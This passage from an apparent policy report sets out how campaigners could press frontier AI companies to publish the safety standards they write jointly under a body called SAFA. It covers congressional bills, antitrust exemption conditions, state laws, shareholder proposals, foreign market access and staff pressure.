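These rights belong in the letter of acceptance, together with a right to resign and explain why. A group should also decide in advance when it will leave, for example after two drafts without written replies. If it resigns, it can publish its unanswered objections, giving legislators and journalists specific points to raise with the companies. A group that signed a broad confidentiality agreement may have to leave without saying why, while the sponsors continue to list it as an organisation they consulted.

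## Putting pressure on those whose consent the companies need

A group that resigns from SAFA can take its unanswered objections to people whose help the sponsors want. No parliament has to ratify SAFA's rules, but AI companies would like Congress to shield them from lawsuits and replace state laws. They also depend on investors, foreign customers and their own staff. Congress and each of these groups can ask for something in return for their help, though the companies can sometimes manage without it.

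| What the companies want | Who can withhold it | Decision to target, and when | Realistic demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| An antitrust exemption | Congress | The final defence bill in December 2026, then new bills from January 2027 | Protection only for agreements that the companies publish |
| Federal override of state AI laws | Congress | The reworked FRONTIER Act in 2027 | Keep stronger state laws, and make developers list the standards they share |
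| Official recognition of private auditors | State legislatures and agencies | The choice of a standard for auditors to apply | Recognise only standards that anyone can read |
| Capital | Investors | Shareholder proposals this winter, annual reports in early 2027, any share offering | Disclose each joint standard and what it may cost |
| Access to foreign markets | Foreign governments | Preparations for the Geneva AI summit in June 2027 | Accept a private test only if its rules are public |
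| Skilled staff | Employees | Before SAFA's sponsors adopt a charter | Let staff read the draft and object without punishment |

### The price of overriding state law

Technology companies have wanted a single federal rulebook for years without getting one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA claims that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but the estimate is based on the group's own assumptions.

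Anthropic has also drafted a bill, which would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to a Politico report relayed in October by Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. Anthropic told Reuters that the draft reflected proposals it had already published, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. But the public learned of the draft itself from a leak. A legislator who receives a company's draft bill can publish it.

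Twenty organisations and five individuals signed the letter of 16 September that asked the Senate for binding standards set by the government. Americans for Responsible Innovation posted it, and the other organisations include Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and several AI safety groups. Among the individuals are Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Alex Bores, a New York legislator. The signatories also warned Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards".

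The letter asks for transparent evaluations of models, but it doesn't ask the companies to publish the standards they are writing together. If Congress passes nothing, none of the letter's demands will affect SAFA. The signatories could fix this with a second, shorter letter to the three sponsors.

### What the FRONTIER Act would reveal

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, could make a private standard both visible and enforceable. It would require a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework would have to explain how the company incorporates "widely-accepted" industry practices.

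If Google wrote a SAFA rule into its framework, breaking that rule would violate federal law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office gives a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day. An outside auditor would check compliance every year, and the company would have to publish the auditor's report with sensitive parts removed.

A company could still avoid mentioning SAFA by arguing that a rule used by three developers isn't widely accepted. It could also describe the rule without publishing it. One added sentence would prevent both: "Each framework shall list every safety standard that the developer has agreed with another developer, and link to its text." Annexes that would be dangerous to publish could stay confidential.

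According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte hoped in September that the bill would get a hearing in November and thought the House might vote on it in December. But on 19 November Trahan released a summary of a rewritten version, without the full text. The original would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The new version would leave in force state laws that are more protective. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not accepted the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Like the Grassley whistleblower bill, the bill lapses if Congress doesn't pass it by 3 January 2027.

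Disclosure would be slow even after a quick success. Developers would have a year after enactment to publish their frameworks, so if a law were signed on 1 June 2027, they might publish nothing until June 2028.

### The Senate proposal

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a different bill. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) described a version under which the commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its models. The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks.

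The word "reasonable" could give SAFA legal weight. Reuters could not determine what would count as reasonable, and a company would probably answer that it had followed the industry's standard. US courts have long been wary of that defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a tugboat company lost barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned it about. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court held the company liable because a whole industry can be careless. The senators could write the same principle into their bill and require any company that cites a private standard as proof of care to publish that standard.

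Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). In WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, Cruz said he hoped the two parties would agree on catastrophic risk in the next Congress. As of 4 December, lawmakers had not agreed on the core ideas for a law or whether it should override state rules, according to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

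Democrats will control both chambers from January, with 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats. They still can't pass an ordinary bill without Republican votes, because ending debate in the Senate normally takes 60 votes. Trump has also suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives.

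Committee chairs can demand documents without passing a law, and several incoming chairs have promised investigations. Before January, a campaigner can give them a short list of what to demand: the current SAFA draft, the terms of membership and the names of the people who write the rules. The questioning should be public. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) criticises the nine closed forums that Chuck Schumer held when he last led the Senate's majority. Technology executives had extraordinary access to senators, and the Senate never released a full record. Schumer is the Democrats' leader again, so campaigners could usefully ask him now to rule out more closed forums.

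### A condition for an antitrust exemption

The Banks–Schiff bill would keep the companies' notices of a coordinated delay secret. Congress could instead protect only agreements that the public can read, much as it made publication a condition of fast-track trade votes in 2015. An aide could start from this draft:

> An agreement among frontier developers on the safety of their models is exempt from the antitrust laws only while the developers meet four conditions. First, they publish the whole agreement, with all amendments and official interpretations, by the day it takes effect. They may withhold a passage that would help someone cause serious harm if they give it to the Justice Department and state publicly what it concerns. Second, they publish the name of every company that takes part or pays, and the name and employer of every person who votes. Third, they record the date, attendance,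 proposals, decisions and votes of every meeting, keep these minutes for ten years and give them to the department on request. Fourth, by 31 March each year, each company publishes a report, checked by an independent auditor, that states for each rule whether the company complied. The exemption covers only conduct that the agreement's text requires, including any withheld passage. Anyone may notify the companies in writing that they have missed a condition, and if they don't correct the failure within 30 days, the exemption ends for later conduct. If only one company failed to report, the exemption ends for that company alone. A company that relies on the exemption must prove that it met the conditions.

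The last condition lets anyone send a notice because a Justice Department that favoured the companies might never send one. If somebody later sued, a court would decide whether the notice was right. The minutes would leave out who said what, so engineers could still speak frankly.

The companies might go without the exemption. OpenAI has said it doesn't need one for its current talks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that legitimate safety work doesn't require one. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, has offered to meet any developer with a concern. Companies that only compare test methods could therefore refuse the conditions and continue in private.

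The companies would find it harder to refuse an antitrust exemption that required them to publish their agreement if they wanted to slow down together. Suppose a joint delay costs subscribers $1 billion, and a court could award triple damages of $3 billion. If OpenAI's lawyers put the chance of losing at 20%, the exemption saves the company an expected $600 million, and publishing the text is a small concession. If the chance is 1%, as it might be for an agreement on a common test method, the expected saving is only $30 million, and the company may prefer secrecy.

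Law360 reported that some companies have asked for an exemption for a slowdown, which suggests that they value one. But they could respond to strict conditions by abandoning the slowdown. Critics who think that AI development is dangerously fast should count that as a harm, and might accept weaker conditions to avoid it.

The companies might also publish a vague text. It could say that members "will take appropriate care before releasing dangerous models", while they agreed by private message to delay release until 1 July. The fifth condition is meant to prevent this. Because 1 July isn't in the published text, the delay would have no protection, and a customer could sue over it. To protect a specific limit, the companies would have to publish it. The yearly reports would also expose vague rules, because an auditor can't give a clear yes or no on whether a company took "appropriate care".

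None of this would reveal an agreement that the companies never wrote down. An insider or a lawsuit would still have to do that.

### State laws and private auditors

California's SB 53 already makes some private rules visible by requiring each large developer to publish a framework that explains how it incorporates industry-consensus best practices. If OpenAI adds a SAFA rule to its framework and then breaks it, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty. If several developers add the same wording at about the same time, they may be following a joint rule.

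A federal override could remove this source of information. Trahan's office listed SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 among the frontier-safety laws that the original override targeted. If state duties ended as soon as the federal law took effect, the public could wait a year for replacements. Outsiders could make the modest demand that each state duty continue until the matching federal one begins.

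Two California bills from 2025 concerned the people who check compliance. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it, proposed that the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers. Certified developers would have had a defence against some lawsuits over harm, a strong reason to seek certification. AB 1405, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Legislators often rewrite bills, so an aide should check the latest versions before relying on either.

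Outsiders learn little from a register or a certificate if the auditor applies a secret standard. California, which now registers AI inspectors, could therefore require them to certify companies only against standards that anyone can read for free.

State officials have obtained written promises from a frontier developer before. In 2025 OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose its corporate restructuring, which gave them bargaining power. Both published the agreed terms, which included keeping a safety committee with the power to halt a release.

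### What investors can find out

A company that offers shares to the American public must file a prospectus with the SEC describing the main risks to its business, its directors' outside interests and the lawsuits against the company. It must also attach its most important contracts. A developer can first file confidentially but must publish the filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors. NDTV Profit reported in September that OpenAI had paused a share offering planned for 2026. If OpenAI revives the plan, its prospectus could show whether it expects SAFA's rules to delay products or cost it money.

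The prospectus might also leave SAFA out. A company only has to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and it can black out minor contract terms that it keeps private. An omission therefore doesn't prove that there is no agreement. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* lists directors' duties to shareholders and private lawsuits among the risks of a joint slowdown, so a prospectus is more likely to mention a pacing agreement than a shared test method.

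Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Nvidia are already publicly traded, and their annual reports in early 2027 will be the first since they signed the Accord. Anyone can search the SEC's free database for "Super Intelligence", "Frontier Model Forum" or "Standards Authority", then compare the risk section with the previous year's. A new sentence about joint standards would give a reporter something specific to ask about.

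Shareholders can also put a question to a vote. Under the SEC's long-standing rule, someone who has held $2,000 of shares for three years, or $25,000 for one year, can submit a proposal of up to 500 words. For companies that hold their annual meetings in May or June, the deadline usually falls in December or January. The SEC has been reconsidering the rule, so shareholders need to check the current version first. They could usefully propose that the company publish a list of the AI safety standards it has agreed with competitors.

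The board normally prints a reply beside a shareholder proposal, and the law forbids it to mislead shareholders in that reply. The reply may reveal more than the vote does. In 2024 the main US labour federation proposed that Apple report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines. The proposal failed, but about 37% of the votes supported it, which is enough to worry a board. Alphabet and Meta are harder to pressure this way because their founders hold special shares that carry a majority of the votes.

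Investors may not want the same things as safety campaigners. Reuters reported that AI-related shares fell around the world on the Monday after Amodei and other executives called for a slower pace. A pension fund may therefore oppose a slowdown but still want to know whether the companies it invests in have agreed to one. Campaigners will find more allies among investors if they ask only for disclosure.

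### Access to foreign markets

Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr want governments outside the United States and China to use their markets as leverage. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises their argument. Countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and South Africa, together with EU members, would agree on common safety requirements. A developer could sell in their combined market only if it tested its models before release and let independent auditors check them. The governments would also share testing facilities and a system for reporting incidents. LaForge and Orr want them to have a joint agenda ready for the Geneva summit.

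More than 30 political leaders have endorsed greater coordination and an international AI agency, but endorsing these is easier than closing a market. Each government would need a law or a regulator with the power to refuse a product. A developer might also withdraw from a small market rather than comply. In 2024, Meta held back some models even from the European Union, a very large market, citing uncertainty about the rules. Countries that act together would be harder to leave, though their businesses would lose useful products if a developer left anyway.

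The proposal is mainly about safety, so outsiders would have to add disclosure to it. If Japan or Brazil let developers satisfy the testing requirement with a SAFA test, those governments could insist that the rules and each model's result be public. Otherwise the companies' private standard would become a condition of trade that outsiders couldn't read. A government can start sooner by writing the same requirement into its own contracts for AI services, because it doesn't need a new law to choose its suppliers.

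### Pressure from staff

Frontier developers compete for a small number of skilled researchers, so employees can make demands that the public can't. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. He was back within five days. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a military AI project, and Google decided not to renew the contract.

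Staff pressure can also work against caution. When OpenAI employees demanded Altman's return, many of them expected to sell shares soon. A slowdown might reduce the value of the shares employees hold now.

It is realistic to ask SAFA's sponsors to show the draft to every employee who tests models or works on safeguards, and to give them time to comment before adoption. These employees can tell whether a test measures what it is supposed to, and nobody would have to break a confidentiality agreement for them to review the draft. They can ask management to protect anyone who objects and to answer the main objections in writing. A joint letter is safer than a lone complaint, because a company can't easily dismiss a whole testing team.

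### The case against this pressure

Ferguson's complaint about barriers to entry applies to these conditions too, because an annual compliance report is a heavier burden for a start-up than for Google. Foreign safety tests could have the same effect if every country demanded a different one.

The FRONTIER Act suggests one answer, which is to give larger companies heavier duties. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need continuous assessment by a licensed outside body. Officials could raise these thresholds but not lower them. The model condition avoids the problem by applying only to companies that choose to use the exemption. Those companies could still write a standard that suits them, but their smaller rivals could at least read it.

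The pressure could also delay useful safety work. If campaigners block the exemption until SAFA publishes its rules, cautious lawyers may keep stopping researchers from warning a rival about a shared weakness. Campaigners would do better to accept a narrow exemption for urgent warnings with few conditions, and to save the full list of conditions for common release limits and joint slowdowns. The companies could then no longer cite an emergency to justify secrecy about those agreements.
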